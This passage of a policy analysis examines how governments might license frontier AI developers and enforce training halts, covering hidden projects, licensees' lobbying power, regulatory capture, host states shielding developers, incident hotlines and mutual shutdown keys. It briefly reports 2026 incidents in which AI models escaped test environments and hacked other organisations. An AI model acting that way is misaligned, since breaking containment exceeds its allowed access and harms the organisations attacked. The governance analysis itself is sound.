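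Licensing developers could help more by limiting the spread of research, which chip controls barely affect. A licence could forbid a company to publish its training methods and require it to protect them from spies. If three licensees employed most of the leading researchers, those conditions would cover much of the field's research, and slower algorithmic progress delays every developer outside the scheme. A general law could impose the same secrecy on twenty companies, but officials would have to police more companies, and more employees might leak the methods.

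### Reasons to hide or stay outside

If only three of twenty capable developers received licenses, the other seventeen would be outside the scheme. Their governments could probably stop most of them from training openly, but these developers would still have experienced staff, working code and perhaps chips. Some of their researchers might also move to a country outside the scheme.

Whether an unlicensed developer would risk a hidden project depends on what it could gain and lose. Suppose it would gain *G* from success and lose *L* if caught, and the probability of getting caught is *p*. The project has a positive expected value if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. With an 80% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to be at least a quarter of the gain to deter the project. A halt increases the gain, because anyone who passes the frozen frontier takes the lead. Having few licensees makes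 each licence more valuable, so licensees have more to lose by cheating, but an unlicensed company has no licence to lose. The authority would need other penalties to deter it, such as prison for its executives.

A company might still struggle to profit from a secret model, since customers and regulators would ask where it came from. A government that wanted the model for its intelligence service or armed forces would not have this problem. Secret state projects are therefore probably the greater danger, and domestic penalties would not deter them.

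States also have to decide whether to join a licensing scheme. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear-armed states and required all other members to forgo nuclear weapons. India called this discriminatory and never joined, nor did Pakistan or Israel. India and Pakistan have both tested nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly has them. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Yet nearly every other country accepted the unequal terms, partly in return for help with civilian nuclear technology.

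AI licensing might win over many countries by promising them access to finished models, which they could keep using during a halt. Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would give up little. China would probably find a scheme open to every qualified company easier to accept than one that allowed it only one or two licensees, which would require it to restrain dozens of companies. Negotiations could also take years. *The Closing Window* warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and those expecting no licence would have the strongest reason to do so.

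## The bargaining power of a few licensees

Even if the authority keeps outsiders in check, its own licensees may not obey it. An authority with only three licensees may feel unable to punish any of them. If the three are equally large, shutting one down would remove a third of the country's frontier AI services, compared with a twentieth if there were twenty equally large licensees. The companies can work this out too, so they may expect to go unpunished.

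The objection applies more to punishing a licensee than to the halt itself. Suspending training leaves existing models running, so customers lose nothing at first. But if a licensee ignores the order, the authority needs a penalty it is willing to use, and closing the company could hurt the hospitals, banks and government departments that use its models.

### What gives licensees power

Governments already depend on the leading developers. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* found significant growth in federal AI contracts. In February 2026 the Trump administration barred Anthropic from federal contracts because the company refused to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reported that in October it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement,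 and that the military was struggling to remove Anthropic's models from critical systems. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration was not united on the company.

Yet the government did punish Anthropic, one of its three leading suppliers, and in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company (Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The government could do this partly because OpenAI and others were willing to take over the work. Punishing two suppliers at once would have been much harder. The case also doesn't show that officials would be as firm with a company that trained too fast, since Anthropic was punished for keeping restrictions that the Pentagon wanted removed.

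Licensees also have information that the authority needs. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models. A licensing authority without such staff would have to ask the licensees what a test result meant or how long a safe shutdown would take, and the answers would affect the licensees' profits. With three licensees instead of twenty, officials would have fewer answers to compare and would have to hope that rivalry gave one company a reason to expose another's exaggerations.

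A scarce licence is also profitable, and licensees can spend the profits on lobbying. Olson's argument about small groups applies here too. Suppose a $50 million campaign would end a halt early and earn the licensees $600 million between them. With three equal licensees, each would gain $200 million, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. With twenty, each would gain $30 million, so none would pay for it alone.

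Finally, if there were only three licensees, their chief executives could agree in one conversation to refuse a halt. American antitrust law would not stop them from lobbying together, because the Supreme Court held in the *Noerr* case of 1961 that competitors may jointly petition the government. An agreement to keep training in defiance of an order would have no such protection. It would also be fragile, since a licensee that obeyed the order could take customers from the two that the authority punished.

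### KPMG and HSBC

In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. The firm, which had employed about 85,000 people, collapsed before the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. According to a 2003 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, the four remaining large firms audited companies that made 99% of all sales by American public companies.

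One of the four, KPMG, had sold fraudulent tax shelters that cost the US government at least $2.5 billion. In August 2005 prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charge against the firm if it kept to certain conditions. KPMG admitted wrongdoing, paid $456 million, gave up part of its tax business and accepted an outside monitor. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales explained that convicting an organisation can harm innocent workers and even the national economy. Prosecutors did charge several of the firm's former partners.

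HSBC reached a similar settlement in December 2012. American prosecutors found that the bank had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million and had broken sanctions. HSBC paid about $1.92 billion, roughly five weeks of that year's pre-tax profit, and accepted a monitor for five years. Lanny Breuer, who ran the Justice Department's criminal division, said that HSBC would almost certainly have lost its US licence if charged, and that charges would have destabilised the banking system. A 2016 report by Republican staff of a House committee found that senior officials had overruled colleagues who wanted to prosecute.

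KPMG is the closer match for a scheme with three or four licensees, because prosecutors had just seen five large accounting firms become four. HSBC was one of 28 banks that international regulators then considered important to the whole financial system. Its size protected it even though it had many competitors. Licensing twenty AI developers might therefore achieve little if three of them served most of the customers.

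The two cases are better evidence that an authority would hesitate to revoke a licence permanently than that it would hesitate to order a temporary halt. Prosecutors feared that a conviction would close the company for good, whereas a developer that stops training still has its staff, models and income.

Regulators have been more willing to suspend part of a large company's business for a limited time.

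| Company | What the authority suspended | Length | What happened to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernst & Young, United States, 2004 | Taking on new public companies as audit clients | Six months | Kept its existing clients and its place among the big four |
| ChuoAoyama, PwC's Japanese affiliate, 2006 | Legally required audits for most clients | Two months | Lost many clients and dissolved in 2007 after another scandal |
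| BNP Paribas, United States, 2015 | Some dollar payments, in the business lines that had broken sanctions | One year | Had already pleaded guilty and paid almost $9 billion, but stayed in business |
| PwC Zhong Tian, PwC's mainland Chinese firm, 2024 | Its business in mainland China | Six months | Lost many clients |

The American regulators imposed narrow suspensions that largely spared existing customers, and both companies did well afterwards. The Japanese and Chinese suspensions interrupted work that clients needed, so the clients went to rivals. A training halt would be more like the American cases as long as the developer could keep serving customers. If the halt covered every licensee, none would fall behind another while it lasted.

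### The request to pause cryptography research

In 2026 the US government tested how the leading developers would respond to a request to stop. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies reported the weaknesses to the government. VandeHei writes that the companies also believed they could plausibly break widely used encryption with enough compute, and that the administration asked them to pause the work.

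Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused this work at the NSA's request. Google's cryptography research came to a near standstill in November, and Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied.

The companies' public account was different. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they were adding safeguards against new attacks on cryptography. They announced no pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies may have paused without saying so,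 but an outsider could not have learned from the statement whether the research had stopped.

If the reports are right, three companies stopped valuable work within a few months of a private request, without a public order or the risk of losing a licence. That supports the view that a government can easily deal with a handful of developers. The request may have carried an implied threat, though, because the same government had already blacklisted Anthropic and forced two of its models off the market. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models in what resembles a secret regulatory regime. Private dealings with a few companies can be quick, but the public can't easily tell whether officials are controlling the companies or giving in to them.

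The pause was also far smaller than a training halt, because it covered one field of research and the companies could go on training and selling models. Sam Altman called encryption a special case because of the government's strong interest in it, and said the government was right to make such decisions. He might not say the same about an order to stop OpenAI's main training runs.

Even this pause caused resentment. One source told Reuters that it had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. Most published estimates put the gap higher. The NSA is now considering firmer rules, including security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work and a requirement to show the agency important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these rules would be formal or who would enforce them.

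### Political spending

AI developers, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

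The newer companies account for most of the growth in lobbying spending. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million. Google spent about $6.5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years.

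*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks that spent money on elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

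The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who helped write the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future's allies spent $4.8 million on a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who also lost. Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that a backlash in both parties was leading the super PACs to change tactics.

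In 2026, then, a few rich companies did not unite, and their spending achieved little. Both could change during a halt. Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders disagree about regulation, but a long halt would cost both companies a lot of money, which could unite them. They could also spend far more. Campaign Legal Center puts the value of each company at close to $1 trillion. If a halt threatened to cut that by 1%, each company would stand to lose about $10 billion, more than 1,300 times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on lobbying in the third quarter.

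A larger group of licensees could also resist a halt. About 17,000 car dealers, working through their trade association, persuaded Congress to exempt most of them from the new consumer finance regulator it created in 2010. An association overcomes the free-rider problem Olson described by collecting dues from everyone, and dealers also have voters and employees in every congressional district. Three AI companies have more money per company but less local support. In November voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan.

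### Capture and entrenchment

*The Closing Window* predicts that AI companies will lobby against restraint and perhaps use their own models to sway public opinion. A less visible danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) sees this danger in Amodei's September essay. He thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that every proposal in the essay benefits Anthropic and that the company would revise any proposal that hindered it.

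Karpf is especially sceptical of embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who does similar work beside those employees for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. If the industry pays evaluators enough to prevent this, they depend on its money. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's work for Enron. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the company and $27 million for other services, so a strict audit could have cost it both fees.

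This objection is strong against voluntary monitoring but weaker against licensing. Karpf accepts that supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Licensing would give evaluators the same backing, and a levy on licensees could fund their pay without letting any company choose them. Evaluators would still be tempted by jobs at licensees, but the authority could make them wait two years before accepting one and pay them for the delay.

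Critics also suspect that companies want licensing because it would protect them from competition. When Amodei asked in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep new competitors out.

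A licensing authority that never admits newcomers has nobody to replace a licensee that disobeys an order to halt. American airline regulation shows how newcomers can be shut out. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, and between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start new scheduled airlines and approved none.

The same history gives some support to the reply that licensees might welcome a halt if it also binds their rivals. In 1971 the Board let American, TWA and United agree to cut flights on several transcontinental routes, where competition had left them with too many empty seats. Each airline was glad to fly less as long as the others did. AI developers could save enormous sums by training less, and the leaders' public support for pacing in September suggests that some of them find that attractive.

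A halt would preserve the leading company's advantage, so a licensee in third place would lose the chance to catch up and may lobby hardest to resume training. Licensees might also resist ending a halt, because they could sell existing models for years without paying to develop new ones, protected by a ban on competitors.

### Remedies

An authority can limit the licensees' power by making some decisions before a dispute begins. For example, it could set a test result that automatically suspends training, so that no official has to confront the company. Congress did something similar with banks in 1991, after regulators had let failing savings institutions stay open at great public cost. If a bank's equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must normally take it over within 90 days. In 2011 the GAO found that the system had not prevented heavy losses in the financial crisis, partly because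 a bank's equity tends to fall only after its other problems are serious. An AI test would probably be harder to define than a ratio of equity to assets, so licensees would lobby over the pass mark instead. That would still be an improvement, because the public could follow the argument and nobody would yet know which company would fail.

A licence bond would give the authority a penalty that doesn't affect customers. Each licensee would deposit money with the authority and lose it for breaking a halt. Suppose a company deposits $10 billion, about 1% of the value of OpenAI or Anthropic, and has an 80% chance of getting caught if it cheats, in which case it also loses whatever it gained. The bond deters cheating as long as the company expects to gain less than $40 billion if it isn't caught. That would be enough to deter many violations, but not one that could win the company the whole AI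 race.

Any financial guarantee from licensees has to be backed by actual funds. American coal companies must post bonds to pay for restoring the land they mine, but regulators have let some of the largest promise to pay instead. Three of these companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of such promises outstanding. An AI authority would face the same pressure to trust its biggest licensees.

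The authority could also have the power to install managers at a company that disobeyed. The best precedent is the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that owned or guaranteed about half of all American mortgages. Over one weekend in September 2008, their regulator took control of both and replaced their chief executives, and they went on financing mortgages. This shows that a government can take over companies it can't do without. But both were close to failure and needed public money, so they were in no position to resist.

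Staff at a healthy AI company might refuse to work for the new managers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The new managers would need few staff to keep training switched off, but many more to run the company's services safely. The power would work best if the authority had already trained a team to use it.

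Letting developers serve customers during a halt is probably the most useful of these measures. *The Closing Window* favours it because it makes restraint less expensive and politically easier. Users would keep the models they rely on, so a company couldn't credibly warn that obeying the order would shut down hospitals. The AI Futures Project's simplest halt rule, under which companies use their chips only for outside customers, already allows this. Licensees would still have plenty of income for lobbying, though, and the measure wouldn't help if the danger came from a model already in use.

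To punish a licensee more severely, the authority would need other companies ready to take over that licensee's customers. It could require each licensee to store a protected copy of its weights, which another licensee could run if the first lost its licence, though the copies would be tempting targets for thieves. Large customers could also build their systems to work with at least two suppliers. The Pentagon's difficulties show how slow switching can be without preparation.

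The remaining licensees would need spare chips as well. If one of three equal companies closed, the other two would each have to serve 50% more customers. With five companies the increase would be 25%, and with twenty about 5%. During a halt, the chips that licensees normally use for training would be idle, so the authority could replace a licensee more easily than before the halt. Going from three licensees to five would halve the extra load on each remaining company while adding only two companies to supervise.

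## Governments that protect the developers they host

Licence bonds, replacement managers and automatic suspensions all depend on a government willing to use them. An international authority could order OpenAI to halt, but it would have no police to enforce the order. It would need American marshals to enter the building, American judges to uphold the fines and, if the company still refused, an American utility to cut the power. It would depend on Chinese officials in the same way to stop DeepSeek.

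The order might not bind an American company. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not directly enforceable in American courts, because Congress had not passed legislation to implement the treaties behind it. The Court also held that the president could not make the judgment binding alone. Congress could pass a law making a licensing authority's orders binding, but a later Congress could repeal it.

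When a state ignores its obligations, the usual last resort is the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any resolution. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

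The three leading developers are American, and most of those close behind are Chinese, so the American and Chinese governments could effectively veto an international halt. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have some influence because they could withhold the machines, chips and memory that new data centres need, but chips already installed in the United States would keep running.

Any government that hosts a licensed developer can prevent a complete halt by refusing to enforce it, however many developers it hosts. Suppose each host government would enforce an order to halt with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Two governments would both enforce it 64% of the time, whether they hosted three licensees in total or thirty. If the licensees were spread across five countries, all five governments would enforce it only 33% of the time, though a single refusal would then leave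 fewer developers training.

### When a host enforces and when it shields

A host that enforces a halt protects its own people from whatever harm the training might have caused, and avoids any penalty that other states attach to refusing. It loses some income and, if its rival keeps training, perhaps its lead. A self-interested host would therefore enforce the halt when

*B* + *F* > *C* + *qL*,

where *B* is the expected harm it avoids, *F* the foreign penalties for refusing, *C* the economic cost of the halt, *L* the value of its lead, and *q* the probability that the rival keeps training.

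Suppose a halt removes a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost the host $25 trillion, somewhat less than a year of American output. *B* is then $250 billion. Suppose also that the halt costs $100 billion and the lead is worth $500 billion. These figures are invented, but they show which beliefs would change the decision.

| What the host believes | Gain from enforcing | Loss from enforcing | Choice |
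|---|---|---|---|
| The rival has a 10% chance of continuing | $250 billion | $150 billion | Enforce |
| The rival has a 50% chance of continuing | $250 billion | $350 billion | Shield |
| The same 50% chance, but refusing would bring $150 billion in foreign penalties | $400 billion | $350 billion | Enforce |
| The rival has a 10% chance of continuing, but the risk of disaster is only 0.1% | $25 billion | $150 billion | Shield |

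Without foreign penalties, the host government supports a halt only if it puts the chance that its rival will continue training below 30%. Better verification can help by lowering that estimate, but it can't win over a government that already trusts its rival to stop and doesn't believe in the danger.

A self-interested host also ignores harm to everyone else. If an AI-assisted cyberattack would cost the world $100 trillion and a quarter of the damage would fall on the host, the host would count only that quarter. This matters less for human extinction, because the host's own citizens would die too. A government that shielded its developers despite that risk would probably do so because it thought the risk was tiny.

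A host government's response also depends on whom the authority orders to stop. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would stop only the company whose model failed a test. The rival state's developers could then lawfully continue, so *q* is 1. A host with three leading companies might accept such an order because the other two could preserve its lead, but a host with one licensee would be giving up its whole frontier programme. Allowing each country a single licence would therefore make it harder to stop one licensee alone, though not necessarily harder to stop them all.

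### The Boeing 737 MAX

The market for large airliners nearly has one licensee per host. Boeing builds them in the United States and Airbus in Europe, and each company's home regulator leads the certification of its aircraft.

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. Another had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. China and Indonesia grounded the model on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March.

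The American regulator, the FAA, defended the aircraft during those two days. It told foreign regulators on 11 March that the MAX was airworthy, and its acting head said the next day that he saw no basis for grounding it. Boeing's chief executive called President Trump to vouch for its safety. Canada grounded the MAX on the morning of 13 March, and the United States followed that afternoon.

The FAA explained that satellite data and evidence from the crash site had revealed similarities between the two accidents. That is a reasonable ground for acting when it did, and a two-day delay is short. But the FAA had known more than foreign regulators from the start. After the first crash, it had estimated that the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if the flight-control software wasn't fixed. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

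China, which acted first, also had a conflict of interest, since it was in a trade war with the United States and was developing an airliner to compete with the MAX. An AI authority should expect governments to judge a rival country's models dangerous more readily than their own.

The MAX case may overstate how easily other countries could move a host government on AI. Only 74 of the 387 MAX aircraft in service belonged to U.S. airlines, and every country controls its own airspace, so foreign regulators could stop most of the flights without U.S. consent. By the time the FAA acted, most of the fleet was already grounded, so holding out would have achieved little. Foreign governments don't have this control over training in Texas or Virginia. They can bar a developer from selling the finished model in their countries, but the developer can keep training for customers elsewhere or for its own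 use.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

When the heads of the leading American companies called for a slower pace on 12 September, their government was unsympathetic. Trump answered the next day that "whoever wins AI, wins", and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium, saying China would overtake the United States (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Trump also called the companies' concerns a hoax and said the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

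A reliable way to check that China had stopped might answer Johnson's objection, but it would not be enough for Trump, who also denied the danger.

The same administration had nevertheless forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. Garekar attributes that order to a fear that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Officials later reportedly asked several companies to pause research on breaking encryption. Both interventions concerned direct threats to American security, so they show that Washington will restrain its developers for its own reasons. They are weaker evidence that it would do so because an international authority asked.

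Trump said much the same in November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", although he accepted that AI had some "bad elements". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that China's president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain under human control.

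Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement and added that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The military agreement was probably easier to reach than an agreement to halt training would be, since it left both countries free to train any model they wanted.

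Xi also gives up less by supporting cooperation than Trump would, because a joint halt would stop the United States, which is ahead, as well as China. It would, however, keep China in second place while it lasted. China has the power to stop a company. In November 2020 its regulators suspended the share offering of the financial company Ant Group, which would have been the largest ever, two days before trading was to begin. Nobody knows whether they would act as firmly on a foreign inspector's finding.

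### The incident hotline

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They announced it after Xi's state visit to Washington in September, along with AI talks scheduled for November (Wu (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Economic officials had discussed early warnings of potential threats beforehand, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. But the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*).

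Two governments could use a hotline to send the warning that triggers an emergency pause, and to tell each other promptly that their developers had stopped. When OpenAI paused training in September, the public apparently learned of it five days late. Inspectors would still need to check a rival government's message, but they would know when to start.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements. The quoted wording creates a channel for communication but does not require either side to stop anything. Either side can also refuse to answer a hotline. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined.

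### The European investigations

The European Union hosts none of the three leading developers, so it has less reason to shield them. In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents in which their models got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission said publicly only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

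The Commission wanted to know whether the models had attacked any organisations based in the EU. People familiar with the matter thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk despite the AI Act's exemption for research, but legal experts had questioned this in October. Even if the Commission wins that argument, its fines and market restrictions would not stop a training run in America.

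By 6 December there was no formal investigation for the US government to oppose, but its response to earlier European cases suggests it might oppose one. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business, Trump threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs. That December the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million, and American officials called the fine an attack on American companies. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law behind the fine, from entering the country.

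Those disputes were about competition and online speech, and the White House might react differently to a company whose models had hacked other firms. But threatening foreign penalties influences a host government only if the countries threatening them are prepared for retaliation. If refusing a halt would cost the United States $150 billion in lost European business, and American tariffs would cost Europe just as much, Washington might reasonably expect Europe to back down.

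### A single Western project

Some plans would merge the Western developers into one project, probably with close government involvement. A host government that wanted a halt would then be asking its own programme to stop. In a rough research note for Forethought, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider whether such a merger would make the race with China better or worse.

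Hadshar and Davidson's best argument for a merged project, as it bears on a halt, is that it could combine its members' chips, develop AI faster and build a larger lead. That lead would let the United States stop for longer at the most dangerous stage, when AI has reached human level but is not yet superintelligent. They acknowledge that speeding up in order to slow down later is somewhat paradoxical.

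But the lead might not grow. China could respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying harder to steal the American model. It might even blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The Western project could also become bureaucratic and less inventive without competitors.

Hadshar and Davidson also warn that a government that creates the project partly to beat China may find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead. Officials who had justified an enormous programme by the need to win would have to explain why they were stopping.

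Suppose separate companies would have a six-month lead, and there is a 50% chance that the government would use all of it for a pause. The expected pause is then three months. If merging the companies doubled the lead to twelve months, the expected pause would be longer only if that chance stayed above 25%. The merger could therefore help even if it made the government considerably less willing to stop, but Hadshar and Davidson don't estimate either effect, and good estimates seem hard to obtain.

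The Manhattan Project partly supports the political worry. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would do so first. By late 1944 American intelligence had strong evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, yet the work continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who resigned when he learned this, is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. The war with Japan gave the government another motive to continue, so momentum may not have been the only thing that kept the project going.

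Hadshar and Davidson think centralising is probably harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power in one project, but they are very uncertain. They also expect fewer projects to mean closer ties with the government, since officials can give each one more attention. This suggests that two or three licensed companies might become national champions that the government is reluctant to stop, without gaining the longer lead that a single project would get from pooled chips. Much would depend on why the government created the licences, since officials could more easily suspend a licence meant to keep training safe than one meant to beat China.

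### Plan A: each state stops its own companies

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, leaves enforcement to the host states but lets their rivals check compliance. In the scenario, the United States and China declare their data centres and temporarily stop new training, probably by limiting chips to inference. After long negotiations, training resumes under a regime called Total Research Transparency. Frontier companies have to publish their algorithms and let others examine their models, but they keep the weights private. If one government objects to the other's research, the two can discuss it and perhaps agree on a ban. These measures delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

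The plan is credible only if each government believes that it can detect any large secret project and that the other will restrain its own companies when asked, which is the host problem again. AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, and assumes in the scenario that the American government acts in the best interests of the country and the world. It expects strong opposition from the leading American companies but doesn't explain how a government as sceptical as the present one would come to overrule them.

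Under Plan A, China would give up some freedom to race but would no longer face an American lead that grew without limit. AI Futures Project thinks the United States should want the deal for safety. It prefers the deal to a complete, open-ended pause, which it thinks might collapse within about a decade and set off another race. If a halt is likely to end anyway, host governments may find it easier to accept one that includes an agreed process for resuming training.

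Opening the research to everyone is also dangerous, because anyone could use an efficient new method. In the discussion after the plan was announced, one commenter preferred to keep the research secret, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another pointed out that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, and each could use it without the other knowing. Governments could cheat more easily than almost anyone they were policing, because they have more chips and expertise than most outsiders.

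### Keys in a rival's hands

Mutual shutdown keys would let a rival stop training without the host's help, but the host would still have the chips. If American chips ran until Beijing sent a command to stop, the Americans could defeat the system by cutting the connection. Chips that stop unless they keep receiving new signals, as in Aguirre's plan, would avoid that problem. Engineers would still have to make them impossible for the host to modify, even with years of access and a national laboratory.

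The host would need to trust that its rival would use the key only for safety. Washington might suspect that Beijing would withhold the signal during a trade dispute or a crisis over Taiwan. No government would accept that risk for chips that ran its air defences, so the keys would probably have to cover only training clusters. Inspectors would then have to check that nobody was training models on other chips.

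Requiring more than one keyholder to agree to a shutdown could prevent some abuse. Suppose five states each have an independent 5% chance in a given year of withholding their signal for a bad reason. If any one of them could stop training, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 23%. If it took two, the chance would fall to about 2%. But the host's allies might then refuse to join a justified shutdown, so the same rule would also make it easier for the host to shield its developers.

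The United States and Britain once shared control of nuclear missiles in roughly this way. From 1959 to 1963, launching Britain's Thor missiles required a British officer and an American officer to each turn a key. But the two countries were close allies, either could prevent a launch by doing nothing, and neither had to let an adversary shut down part of its economy.

### Data centres in third countries

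Plan A also proposes that each rival build its new data centres where the other could easily reach them. China's would go in Canada, next to the United States, and America's would go in Mongolia, next to China. If the agreement collapsed, the neighbouring power would move to seize the chips, and their owner would destroy them to prevent this. Plan A calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Canada and Mongolia would receive money, jobs and a share in the new AI economy.

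Each side would have to believe that most of the other's computing power was really abroad, and building it up there would take time. If a country's computing power doubled every year and all its new chips went to the third country, half would be there after one year and seven eighths after three. Until most of it was there, a government that broke the agreement could keep training at home. It could also copy its models home at any time, so seizing the buildings would take away its means of training new models but leave it with the ones it already had.

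The owner would also need a reliable way of destroying its chips and a reason to use it. A government might hesitate to wreck hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment while there was still a chance of saving the agreement. If the agreement broke down and the chips survived, the race would resume with far more computing power than before. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building the data centres makes sense only if verification and chip destruction are both reliable and hidden projects are dangerous enough to justify scaling up quickly.

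The third country would itself become a host and would control the power supply. Belgium's experience shows that this position can be uncomfortable. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, most of it held at Euroclear, a financial company in Brussels. When other EU countries wanted to use the money to finance a loan to Ukraine in 2025, Belgium resisted, partly because it feared that Russia would make it pay compensation. The freeze also gave every government a reason not to keep valuable assets within a rival's reach.

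### Threats of sabotage

If a host refused to stop a dangerous project, rival states could try to stop it themselves. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this threat could deter any country from trying to gain control through superintelligent AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A rival might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run and, in an extreme case, bomb the data centre.

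A threat of attack would work only if the host believed that its rival could find the project in time, damage it seriously and survive the retaliation. The host would also need assurance that the attacks would stop if it complied, or it would have little reason to do so. The United States and China are nuclear powers, so a threat to bomb a data centre in either country may not be believable unless the attacker thinks letting the project continue would be nearly as bad as war. A cyberattack is less likely to start a war, but the host could repair the damage and restart training from a saved checkpoint.

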